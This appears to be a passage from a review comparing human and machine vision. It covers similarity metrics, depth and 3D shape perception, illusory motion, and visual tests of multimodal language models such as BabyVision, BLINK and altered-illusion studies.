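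Once researchers have fitted a perceptual distance, they use it in place of people's judgements. *What Comes Next?* (2026) used DreamSim to compare AI-generated pictures for the next page of a story with the real ones. Across 32 system configurations, the average distance had a correlation of −0.98 with a similarity score from the network CLIP. Both measures come from networks, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would rank the systems in the same order. The agreement also doesn't show whether the generated pictures continue the story sensibly.

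The same human votes can end up in both training and testing. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) turned DreamSim's sets into training questions for a multimodal model. The researchers first had to remove near-duplicates of their test images, because the test came from the same source.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Scientists often look for the best model of human vision by re-weighting each network's representations and comparing how well the networks then predict people's judgements. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show that this can give the wrong answer. They fitted 20 networks to the THINGS choices, varying how much the fitting could re-weight the representations. The table shows how often five of these networks matched people's choices on new images.

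| Network | No fitting | Each number rescaled | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (captions) | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 (category labels) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR (images without labels) | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 (category labels) | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (category labels) | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

Without fitting, the best and worst of the 20 networks were almost 17 percentage points apart. With a full matrix, which has about a million adjustable weights for CLIP ResNet-50, the difference shrank to 9 points. The ranking also changed, with SimCLR moving from well behind ResNet-50 to ahead of it. Several networks came close to the top, and none was significantly better than all the others.

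Nobody knows the true model of human similarity judgements, so researchers can't check directly whether the winning model is the right one. Avitan and Golan replaced people with simulated participants whose answers came from a known network. They first fitted each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and set its temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do. One network then generated answers to new sets of images. The researchers returned all 20 networks, including that one, to their original representations and fitted each to part of the simulated data. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should be the best at predicting the remaining answers.

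They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data, using each network as the source 30 times. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand simulated choices for fitting, the method found the right network in less than 20% of cases. With 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, it was still right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it was right less than 80% of the time.

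A network can be worse than another network at predicting its own answers, possibly because its matrix has to be fitted again. The matrix used to generate the answers was fitted to millions of human choices, but the one used in the comparison was fitted to limited, noisy data. If the original fit had changed the network's representations a great deal, a network whose representations were closer to people's from the start could predict the answers more easily. The results are consistent with this explanation, since networks whose representations had shifted most were harder to identify, and CLIP ResNet-50, whose representations had shifted little, often predicted best when another network had generated the data.

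Giving every network a matrix of the same size didn't help. When the researchers added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off near 70%. The method misidentified even the type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) in more than a quarter of cases.

Limiting the fit makes the right network easier to identify, but then all the networks predict people's judgements less well. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen to make them disagree, and restricting the re-weighting to biologically justified changes. The exact success rates depend on their 20 networks and on the odd-one-out task. Identifying the right model is probably harder in real experiments, because the true model of human vision is unlikely to be among the candidates.

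Because of this problem, high agreement after fitting is poor evidence that a network and people share the same representations. The 2022 findings about training goals are better supported, because they also held before any fitting. The problem doesn't undermine the 2025 training method as engineering, since a network can be useful whether or not it works like a brain.

### Whose judgements count

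Most visual tasks have answers that don't depend on human opinion. A photographed snake belongs to a particular species, whatever people call it. Similarity is different, because no measurement can show that a fox is really more like a cat than like a starfish. Foxes are more closely related to cats, but ancestry is a separate question. When the question is simply which images are alike, people's judgements are the reference by definition, so a machine can predict them more or less well but can't be right where everyone is wrong.

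The choice of participants therefore matters a great deal. The Levels participants were online volunteers fluent in English, aged 18 to 50 and about 32 on average. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, but their method trains every student model towards a single standard. Expertise probably matters too, since a botanist may group flowers by family where most people would group them by colour. A shopping site that suggests similar products should follow its customers' judgement, while a herbarium may prefer the botanist's.

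THINGS can't reveal much about such differences, because only one person judged most of its sets. If 60% of people grouped objects by use and 40% by material, a model that always went by use would match 60% of the answers, and the minority's perfectly consistent answers would look like random disagreement.

Judgements also depend on the instructions. The Levels instructions let people judge by meaning or appearance, whereas the arrangement tasks required them to form meaningful groups. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) had people compare images on a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. If people had been asked to compare the backgrounds of the fox, the starfish and the cat, they might also have chosen the cat, as the networks did. The networks in the odd-one-out experiments received no instructions, so they may disagree with people partly because they compare different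 aspects of the images.

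## Comparing perception of depth, three-dimensional shape and motion

Distance, solid shape and movement are physical facts, unlike similarity, so people can be wrong about them even when they all agree. Researchers can therefore check both human and machine judgments against these facts rather than against human opinion.

### Three comparisons instead of one

A physical truth allows three scores:

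- the machine against the truth, which gives the machine's accuracy
- the person against the truth, which gives the person's accuracy
- the machine against the person once the truth is accounted for, which measures whether they make the same errors

The true depth, shape or motion is known from instruments or from the way researchers made the images. NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor photographs, includes distances from a depth sensor, and KITTI, a collection of street scenes, includes distances from a laser scanner on a car. When a computer has generated an object or a film, the researchers know the shapes and movements exactly.

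Like error consistency, the third score has to discount the agreement that comes from both observers being right. For distances, researchers use a partial correlation. If *m*, *h* and *t* are the machine's estimates, the human estimates and the true distances for the same points, it is

*r*(*m*, *h* | *t*) = (*r*ₘₕ − *r*ₘₜ*r*ₕₜ) / √[(1 − *r*ₘₜ²)(1 − *r*ₕₜ²)]

where *r*ₘₕ is the ordinary correlation between the machine's and the human estimates, and so on. The result is 1 if the two sets of errors rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

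Suppose a person and two machines estimate the distances of five objects in a photograph of a room.

| Object | True distance | Person (invented) | Machine A (invented) | Machine B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 2.0 m | 1.6 m | 1.4 m | 2.2 m |
| Table | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 3.6 m | 3.2 m |
| Lamp | 4.0 m | 4.4 m | 4.4 m | 3.6 m |
| Door | 5.0 m | 5.2 m | 4.8 m | 4.4 m |
| Window | 6.0 m | 5.6 m | 5.8 m | 6.6 m |

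The machines are equally accurate, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.44 metres. Both also correlate strongly with the person, at 0.98 for A and 0.88 for B, because all three roughly follow the true distances. The correlation with the truth is 0.9731 for the person and 0.9552 for each machine. For machine A, the partial correlation is therefore

(0.9816 − 0.9552 × 0.9731) / √[(1 − 0.9552²)(1 − 0.9731²)] ≈ 0.76.

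It is −0.76 for machine B. Machine A tends to err in the same direction as the person, and machine B in the opposite direction. Neither their accuracy nor their ordinary correlation with the person shows this difference.

The formula removes only the part of the estimates that is linearly related to the true values. If a person and a machine both increasingly underestimate far distances, the nonlinear part of that shared error remains and raises the score.

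### Judging distance from one photograph

A single photograph doesn't determine the distances in it, because a small chair nearby and a large one further away can produce the same image. People and networks must both rely on what they have learned about typical scenes. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) tested whether this leads them to make the same mistakes.

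The researchers marked eight points in each of 654 photographs from NYU Depth V2 and asked people online to estimate the distance to each point in metres. Participants judged four points at a time by adjusting bars on the screen. Excluding outliers left 742 participants and about 19 answers per point.

People's averaged answers had a typical error of 1.26 metres, and their errors were largely systematic. When the researchers randomly split the participants in half and averaged each half's answers, the partial correlation between the halves was about 0.81. Excluding the outliers barely changed this.

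One shared error was depth compression, in which people underestimate far distances more and more. The curve that best fits the answers is

judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.81.

People judge a point 8 metres away to be at about 6.5 metres, and a point 2 metres away to be at about 2.6 metres, according to this curve. They also judged points low in the picture to be nearer than equally distant points high up. The fitted difference between the bottom and the top of the picture was over four metres.

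This tilt explains many of people's mistakes about which of two points was closer. Their averaged answers put the wrong point in front for 25% of pairs. After the researchers allowed for compression and for each picture's own stretch, shift and tilt, only 3.5% of pairs had an order that the fit didn't explain. All 31 networks that give distances in metres did worse on this measure. The 3.5% may be too low, because the researchers fitted four numbers per picture to only eight points, which they acknowledge risks overfitting. Still, people seem to perceive the layout of a room better than their answers in metres suggest.

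Networks trained on NYU Depth V2 were more accurate than people in almost all cases. Most of the 64 networks showed compression, as people did, but those whose output is in metres generally showed less of it. Partial correlations between networks and people were mostly between 0.15 and 0.2. The highest was about 0.4, half the value between two groups of people. Among the 31 networks whose output is in metres, the partial correlation averaged 0.42 between two networks but 0.19 between a network and people.

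When networks and people share a bias, the causes may differ. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that any observer relies on typical, nearer distances when judging distant surfaces, because these offer fewer clues. But some networks are trained with loss functions that give less weight to errors at long range, which alone could compress their depth estimates.

### Do more accurate depth models err more like people?

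In the indoor study, a network's error in metres had no clear relation to how closely its mistakes resembled people's. But when Kubota and Fukiage split the errors into the stretch, shift and tilt of each picture and whatever was left over, more accurate networks were more like people on every part. The researchers concluded that some human biases may be sensible strategies for dealing with ambiguous pictures.

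Their next study, *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025), complicates this conclusion. They collected new judgements at 16 points in each of 654 indoor photographs and 652 street scenes from KITTI, with about 1,500 people judging each set, and compared these with estimates from 69 models. This time, after adjusting each set of estimates to the true scale, they calculated the partial correlation for each image and averaged the results.

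In both collections, the models most similar to people had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate models tended to make similar errors, even when their designs and training differed, and these errors were unlike people's. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that training for physical accuracy pushes different networks towards similar solutions, while people learn about distance by moving around and handling things.

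A depth model that resembled people on indoor scenes often didn't on road scenes. The correlation between models' similarity scores in the two collections was only 0.28. A single score for how "human-like" a depth model is would therefore be misleading unless the kind of scene is also reported.

The two studies can both be right, because the second didn't split the errors into stretch, shift and tilt, and the undivided errors in the first had already shown a slight peak at intermediate accuracy. But the claim that accuracy makes depth models more human-like now holds only for particular parts of their errors in indoor photographs. In both studies, people also viewed pictures on a flat screen with both eyes. In a real room, the difference between the two eyes' views would help them judge distance, so their errors could be quite different.

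### Recognising a shape from another side

A network can often estimate depth from clues such as blur, shading and texture without knowing the shape of any object. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a test meant to make such clues less useful. Participants again pick the odd one out of three images, but this task has a correct answer. Two of the images show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object.

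The researchers can make the test harder by choosing more similar objects or viewpoints further apart. They used familiar objects such as chairs and cars, and invented shapes, where knowing the names of objects doesn't help. In a variant, participants saw one image and chose which of two others showed the same object.

Guessing is right a third of the time with three images but half the time in the variant. To put both on one scale, the researchers used normalised accuracy:

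normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0%, a perfect observer scores 100%, and an observer who does worse than guessing scores below zero. A normalised score of 78% means about 85% correct answers with three images, or 89% in the variant.

More than 500 people scored 78% on average. The best network was the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from single photographs without labels. It scored 44%, equivalent to about 63% correct with three images. A version with about a thirteenth as many adjustable weights scored 32%, so greater size helped, but the largest version still scored well below people.

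People's advantage depended on having enough time to look. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw such images for less than 100 milliseconds were only about as accurate as the networks, much as Ollikka and colleagues found for objects in unusual poses. In the 2024 study, people took longer on the sets on which DINOv2 did poorly. Eye tracking on some of the images showed that different people looked at the same parts of an object, but the network's internal attention didn't predict where they looked. The researchers suggested that people do better because they examine one part after another and combine what they see.

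### A model trained on several views

Two years later, a network that processes the images in a single pass, without anything like eye movements, reached human accuracy on this benchmark. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, which is trained on sets of photographs of the same scene taken from different positions. It learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible surface is.

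To make these predictions, VGGT has to match points in different photographs that show the same spot in the scene. A network trained on single images never has to do this. It can learn to recognize chairs without learning to tell whether two pictures show the same chair, which the test requires.

VGGT was not trained on the test. For every pixel, it predicts a depth and a confidence in that depth. The researchers gave it the images two at a time. Confidence should be high only when both images show the same object, because those views fit together. The researchers therefore took the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as VGGT's choice.

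| Observer | Normalised accuracy | Equivalent share correct with three images |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% |
| People | 78.9% | 86% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 52% |

VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, so its improvement over DINOv2-Large must come from what it does with that network's output or from how the researchers obtained the answers. They judged DINOv2 by comparing its representations of separate images, whereas VGGT processed two images together. The method matters a good deal, since DINOv2-Large scored 40% in 2024 with a small classifier trained on similar sets.

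Training on several views could plausibly explain the rest, but not all of it, because three other multi-view networks in the study fell short of people. A stronger test would be to train one design twice on the same photographs, once with the views of each scene together and once with each photograph on its own.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Bonnen and colleagues base their claim that VGGT matches human accuracy on a statistical test that found no significant difference (*p* = 0.110), but this result is not evidence that the two are equally accurate. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if VGGT and people were equally accurate. Because 0.110 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, the test does not rule out equal accuracy. A very small or noisy study would probably find no significant difference even if the two differed considerably.

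The range of differences that fit the data is more useful. The test compared averages for 21 combinations of image set and condition, and VGGT was 4.1 percentage points ahead of people. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point behind people to about 9 points ahead. To establish equality, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say 3 points, and the whole interval would have to lie within that limit, but this one extends well beyond it.

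The result does rule out a large human advantage, a striking change from 2024. It also removes a reason to think that a machine needs to look at one part after another to solve the test. Funke and colleagues' results similarly removed a reason to think that a machine needs feedback to solve the puzzles about sameness.

### Similar difficulty and similar timing

The 2026 study also found that people tended to be more accurate on image sets where VGGT was more confident. The researchers measured how much more confident VGGT was in the pair it judged to match than in the other pairs, and sorted the image sets into 30 groups by this margin. People got 63.0% right in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest, and the correlation between margin and accuracy across groups was 0.83.

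For response times, they looked for the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the correct answer appeared and remained through all later layers. People took about 3.2 seconds on the sets that VGGT solved earliest and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved later. The correlation between response time and layer was 0.80, again across groups.

Averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual sets, so these correlations make the match look closer than it is. When the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation between solution layer and response time was 0.159. This was still highly statistically significant, so the two are related beyond what confidence explains, but only weakly.

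The confidence result concerns difficulty rather than shared errors, which error consistency would test more directly. Any two observers would probably find it hard to tell similar objects apart or to handle large changes of viewpoint, whatever method they used. Bonnen and colleagues warn that the match in timing may also reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared method, because people solve these sets with a series of eye movements and VGGT makes none.

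VGGT's training also differs from human experience because it included measured depths and camera positions in a fixed coordinate system, while people have to judge both from their own eyes and movements. The result therefore supports the view that a system can learn to perceive shape without built-in knowledge of objects, but not the view that children learn it this way.

### Physical and perceived motion

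Engineers describe motion in a film with optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing how far and in which direction it moves between two frames. They score a network by comparing its arrows with the true ones. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best networks now beat people on many such tests, though they still have trouble with hidden objects and large movements.

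The motion people see can differ from the physical motion. The stripes on a turning barber's pole, for example, move sideways but seem to climb. A network that estimates upward motion is physically wrong but a better model of people than one that correctly estimates sideways motion. In a 2023 study that Kubota and Fukiage describe, Yang and colleagues mapped the motion people perceived in realistic films. Networks shared some of people's simpler errors but often failed to reproduce systematic illusions that depend on later stages of processing.

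One possible reason is that people detect motion in more than one way. *Visual motion processing and human tracking behavior* (2016) describes a first-order system, which responds to moving patterns of light and dark, and a second-order system, which responds to moving changes in other features. For instance, people can see a patch of flickering dots drift across a still background even if the patch is no brighter or darker than its surroundings.

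Dual, a network that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, has a separate channel for each kind of motion. One channel applies filters for moving light and dark to a greyscale version of the film. The other learns more complex features from the colour version and then applies similar filters to them. A later stage merges the two channels and repeatedly combines signals from across the image. Networks in this family reproduce several classic illusions, including the barber's pole and reverse-phi, in which a pattern that swaps light and dark as it moves seems to go backwards.

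### The rotating snakes

The "rotating snakes" are rings of repeated coloured or grey segments. The picture is still, so there is no true motion to control for with a partial correlation, and any rotation in a network's output is an error.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video reproduced the illusion. The network's design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will see and learns from its mistakes. The result appeared to support that theory.

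But the conditions differed from human viewing. In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023), Kirubeswaran and Storrs gave such a network 20 identical frames and measured the motion between its last predictions, so its input had no equivalent of people's eye movements and blinks. They also used simplified images with only two bars, in which people see no motion at a casual glance. This is a useful control, because a network whose predictions also contain motion there has not reproduced what people see.

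In *Motion Illusion-like Patterns Extracted from Photo and Art Images*, Kobayashi, Kosaka and colleagues (2021) tested predictive networks on 1,500 pictures. The networks clearly separated illusions from other images, but they sometimes detected motion in ordinary photographs and paintings where people see none. When the researchers turned those areas into repeating designs, people did perceive some motion, so the networks had found patterns that can produce an illusion.

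Eye movements may not be the only trigger of the illusion in people. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, describe a simple model made of standard motion detectors whose responses level off when the signal is strong. The model predicts illusory motion both when the eyes move across the pattern and when the pattern suddenly appears while the eyes are still. It also predicts the reversed motion that people see with certain shades of grey. People seem to need some change in the image on the retina, and 20 identical frames don't provide continuing change.

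Rosario and colleagues gave ten motion models the missing changes. They showed each model the snakes as a still picture, appearing suddenly after a blank screen, with shifts that imitated small eye movements, and with shifts that imitated large ones. They scored each model's arrows from −1 to 1 against a smooth anticlockwise rotation like the one people report. Control pictures used the same segments in an order that gives people no illusion.

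All but one of the models correctly tracked a disc that was really turning. Most scored close to zero on the illusion. Only Dual produced partly human-like rotation, mainly for the grey and blue-yellow snakes and with small simulated eye movements. It produced almost no rotation for the corresponding controls, so the shift alone didn't cause the effect. But its rotation for red-green snakes was often in the wrong direction, and it never produced the smooth rotation that people see.

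When the researchers removed either channel and retrained Dual, most of the resemblance disappeared. Two other designs trained on the same films did not develop it. Both channels therefore seem to matter in this network, but that doesn't show that people need both to see the snakes turn. Bach and Atala-Gérard's much simpler model, which has only motion detectors for light and dark, explains several features of the illusion. The failure of the ten models is weak evidence about which account of people is right, because none of them has anything like human peripheral vision, where the illusion mostly occurs.

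### When to aim for human errors

The three scores have different uses. A parking system's distance estimates should be as accurate as possible, and people's errors only help to show how hard the task is. A system that copied those errors would judge a wall 2 metres away to be about 2.6 metres away, and the driver might hit it.

A scientific model of human vision should make the same errors as people, and only under the same conditions. A network fails this requirement if its output shows rotation in the Rotating Snakes illusion when its input doesn't change, or shows the red-green version rotating in the opposite direction to the one people see, even if it produces the right rotation in one test.

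Machine vision programs may also need to reproduce human errors when they are used to design things for people to look at. A designer who wants to know whether a patterned wall will seem to move, or whether a painted backdrop will look deep enough on stage, needs a program that predicts what viewers will see rather than the actual motion or depth.

Some researchers hope that human-like errors will also make machines more reliable. Rosario and colleagues suggest that models with human biases may perform better in real scenes, but they didn't test this, and Kubota and Fukiage say it remains unclear whether this is true for depth. A bias towards typical distances can be sensible when a photograph offers few clues to depth. A car with a laser scanner doesn't need that bias because it can measure distances directly.

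## Elementary visual tests for models that answer in words

To test an image-only network on a new task, researchers have to retrain it or work out its choice from its internal numbers. A multimodal model answers in words, so researchers can skip both steps. They can show it a maze from a children's puzzle book and ask the question they would ask a child. This has made much of visual psychology usable for comparing models with people, including tests that clinics give to people with brain damage.

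A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models can score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures, without seeing the pictures. Researchers have therefore turned to tests that require little knowledge and have answers that are hard to guess from the question.

### How a picture reaches the language model

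Most multimodal models join two networks, a vision encoder and a large language model. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A projection layer then converts the tokens into a form the language model can use. The language model processes them together with the words of the question and writes an answer.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) use the term "late fusion" for designs in which the encoder processes the image before the model uses the question. A person asked whether two circles touch will look at the gap between them, but the encoder treats that gap no differently from the blank corners of the page. Detail can then be lost at two main points. The encoder may compress several fine lines into one token, or the language model may fail to use detail that the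 tokens still contain.

### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote programs that draw lines, circles and squares at various sizes and thicknesses, so the right answer is always known. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, so the scores are now out of date.

| Task | Chance | Average of four models | Best model |
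|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two bent lines (0 to 2) | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |
| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
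| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |

The 100% human score in this comparison was expected rather than measured. Chen and colleagues tested adults on comparable puzzles, and the adults scored 88.9% at counting clusters and 89.5% at following tangled lines to their ends. Those puzzles are probably harder, and most of the 2024 differences between human and model scores are too large for human error to explain. Human error could matter in the two-circle test, because some gaps between the circles were only a twentieth of a circle's width and the best model scored 93.6%.

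Familiar pictures influenced the models' answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the circles resembled the Olympic logo. The models also did worse on empty grids than on grids with a word in each cell, which look more like tables in documents. Adding the words raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53%.

### Depth and correspondence in photographs

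*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on questions that people can mostly answer at a glance. In the relative depth test, for example, the model must say which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the correspondence test, it must find the point in a second picture that matches a marked point in the first. People scored 95.7%, GPT-4V 51.3% and Gemini 45.7%.

For the human baseline, two coauthors did each task, and their agreement ranged from 80% to 99% across tasks, according to Fu and colleagues' supplement. Two insiders make a weak baseline, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40 points between people and models.

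That gap has since shrunk. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 79.3% and 84.8% for four 2026 models given the same kind of questions without tools. With a smaller gap, the choice of human participants matters more, because a different pair of people might have scored several points lower than the coauthors.

### Tests from the clinic and the psychology laboratory

Neuropsychologists use batteries of short tests to diagnose problems with a patient's vision, and many of these come with records of how healthy people perform. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed on 51 such tests in late 2024. Twenty-nine came from clinical batteries and 22 from MindSet: Vision, the collection of controlled tests by Bowers and colleagues. The tasks included judging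 whether two lines had the same length or orientation, matching abstract shapes, naming overlapping letters and recognising an object from another side.

For 24 tests, the researchers used published scores from healthy adults. For the other 27, they recruited 60 people online. Clinicians usually consider an impairment significant when a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored in the impaired range on 18 of the 50 tests with the necessary data, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16.

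The three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses. On average they slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, but did much worse at comparing simple lines and at grouping parts into shapes. They named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but made many more mistakes when the same letters and shapes overlapped.

This profile is more informative than the number of impairments, because when nearly all healthy adults get full marks on a test, the standard deviation is tiny and one or two mistakes can count as impairment. Some of the tests had only five items. The profile has a weakness too. Most of the naming questions were in the object-recognition group, so the models may have done well there partly because naming suits them.

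*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2023) tested models on intuitive physics, the everyday understanding that lets people judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, and on judgements about what caused an event. According to the neuropsychological study, the models did worse than people in both areas, and also at understanding other people's minds. These tasks need more than eyesight, so a model that gives the wrong answer about the blocks may have misjudged where they are, or seen them correctly and misjudged what happens next.

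### Where the scores stand in 2026

BabyVision, the test by Chen and colleagues, has 388 puzzles of 22 kinds. The team drew on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Solvers find the piece that fits a gap, follow a line through a tangle, count the blocks in a stack or work out what a folded sheet of paper will look like. About two thirds of the questions are not multiple choice, which makes guessing hard.

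Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The models had particular trouble counting blocks, where the best model score was 20.5% and every adult was right.

Chen and colleagues also say that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, but their data don't support this. They gave a 20-item version to 80 children from a single school, with 20 children in each of four age groups. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds but above the three-year-olds, while most other models scored below the three-year-olds. Not all the puzzles in the full test are easy, since adults got only 77.8% right when matching unfolded cubes.

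Zhan and colleagues report much higher BabyVision scores for newer models. They also tested whether presenting the pictures differently would improve the models' performance. In one condition, a program first resized each picture according to how much fine detail it contained. In another, the model could crop and enlarge parts of the picture. The full method combined the two and showed the whole picture again beside every crop.

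| Model | Original picture | Resized picture | Crop tool | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 56.6% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 51.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 42.6% | 59.4% |

Resizing alone raised the scores by 15 to 24 percentage points, although enlarging a picture adds nothing to what it shows. A large part of the models' shortfall therefore came from how the software presented the pictures. It seems fair to allow resizing in a comparison with people, who can lean closer to a page or look at one corner for longer. Some other tools are more like giving a person a ruler. The full method also lets a model get the colour of a point as numbers, and a model that can write code could measure two lines instead of looking at them.

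The gains may be somewhat smaller on other puzzles, because Zhan and colleagues were testing their own method and had used 50 BabyVision pictures to diagnose the problems it was meant to solve. They also gave the models plenty of time to reason. With the lowest reasoning setting, Kimi-K3's best score fell from 80.8% to 58.1%. In 2024, by contrast, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better on their line and circle tasks with lengthy reasoning (71.6%) than without it (72.8%). *BLINK-Twice* (2025) suggests a possible reason for such results, that written reasoning still depends on what the model took from the picture at the start. More reasoning may help only once the model has perceived the picture accurately.

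The best-known commercial models have also improved. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.1%, about twice the average of 17 other models (26.8%). They were weakest on three-dimensional problems, at 34.6%. VRIQ's items differ from BabyVision's, so these scores can't be compared directly with those in the table.

No reported model score on BabyVision reaches the adult average, but the gap between adults and the best model fell from 44 points in January to 13 points within the year.

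### Did the model understand the question?

A model may fail a visual test because it misunderstands the question, even if it perceives the image correctly. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked every question in two ways and got similar results. They also tried giving the model examples and asking it to think step by step, but neither helped.

Their better evidence comes from changing the pictures while keeping the wording the same. When they moved overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. If its errors had come from misinterpreting the question, they should have continued. Several models also named the circled letter more accurately when the letters were further apart. The models evidently interpreted the tasks correctly and had difficulty because the pictures were crowded.

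In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models visual illusions and matching control pictures, and asked in separate questions whether two targets were the same and whether they were different. A model that understands the questions should answer yes to one and no to the other, even if it has misjudged the picture. GPT-5 gave opposite answers for 92.3% of pairs, and both answers were correct for 61.2% of all pairs. For the other 31.1%, both answers were wrong, so it apparently understood the questions but misjudged the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of pairs, so its mistakes reveal little about its vision.

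The neuropsychological study has no such check. It used one fixed wording for each type of task, close to what a clinician would say, and its researchers acknowledge that other wordings could change the scores. All three models scored below chance on two tests of matching partly hidden shapes. A model that got no useful information from the images should score near chance, so the models may have followed a consistent wrong rule, possibly because they misread the task. The low scores could also be bad luck if the tests had few items.

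*Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the model writes a detailed caption before answering. Keywords from the question, such as "count, intersections, circles", direct the caption to the relevant details. With late fusion, the caption can't change what the encoder extracted from the picture, so any improvement would have to come from the language model making better use of the same tokens.

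Some answers could also be hard to put into words. People solve a maze by drawing a line through it, which is much easier than describing the route. Chen and colleagues therefore asked image generators to draw the solutions to 280 of their puzzles. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any mazes. But these were different systems from the ones that answered in words, and they may have failed because they draw inaccurately. The results don't show how well the language-based models would do if they could point.

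### Recognising an illusion or remembering it

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Many models correctly call them equal. They may have compared the circles accurately or seen the answer many times during training. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by making the circles unequal while keeping the familiar arrangement. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) reported that models see illusions where there are none.

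Sun and colleagues did this for 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, at ten strengths of alteration. They also made control versions without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the two central circles alone. A model got credit only if it answered both opposite questions correctly.

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
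| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 gave the textbook answer whether or not it was true, so its score on the classic illusions was not evidence of accurate vision. Its accuracy also fell on altered pictures without an illusion, so Sun and colleagues divide the fall on illusions by the fall on these controls. For GPT-5 the ratio is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97, which means that altering the pictures lowered its accuracy by about twice as many points when the illusion was present. The researchers conclude that memory overrides what GPT-5 sees. For Claude Opus 4.1 the ratio is 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and perception.

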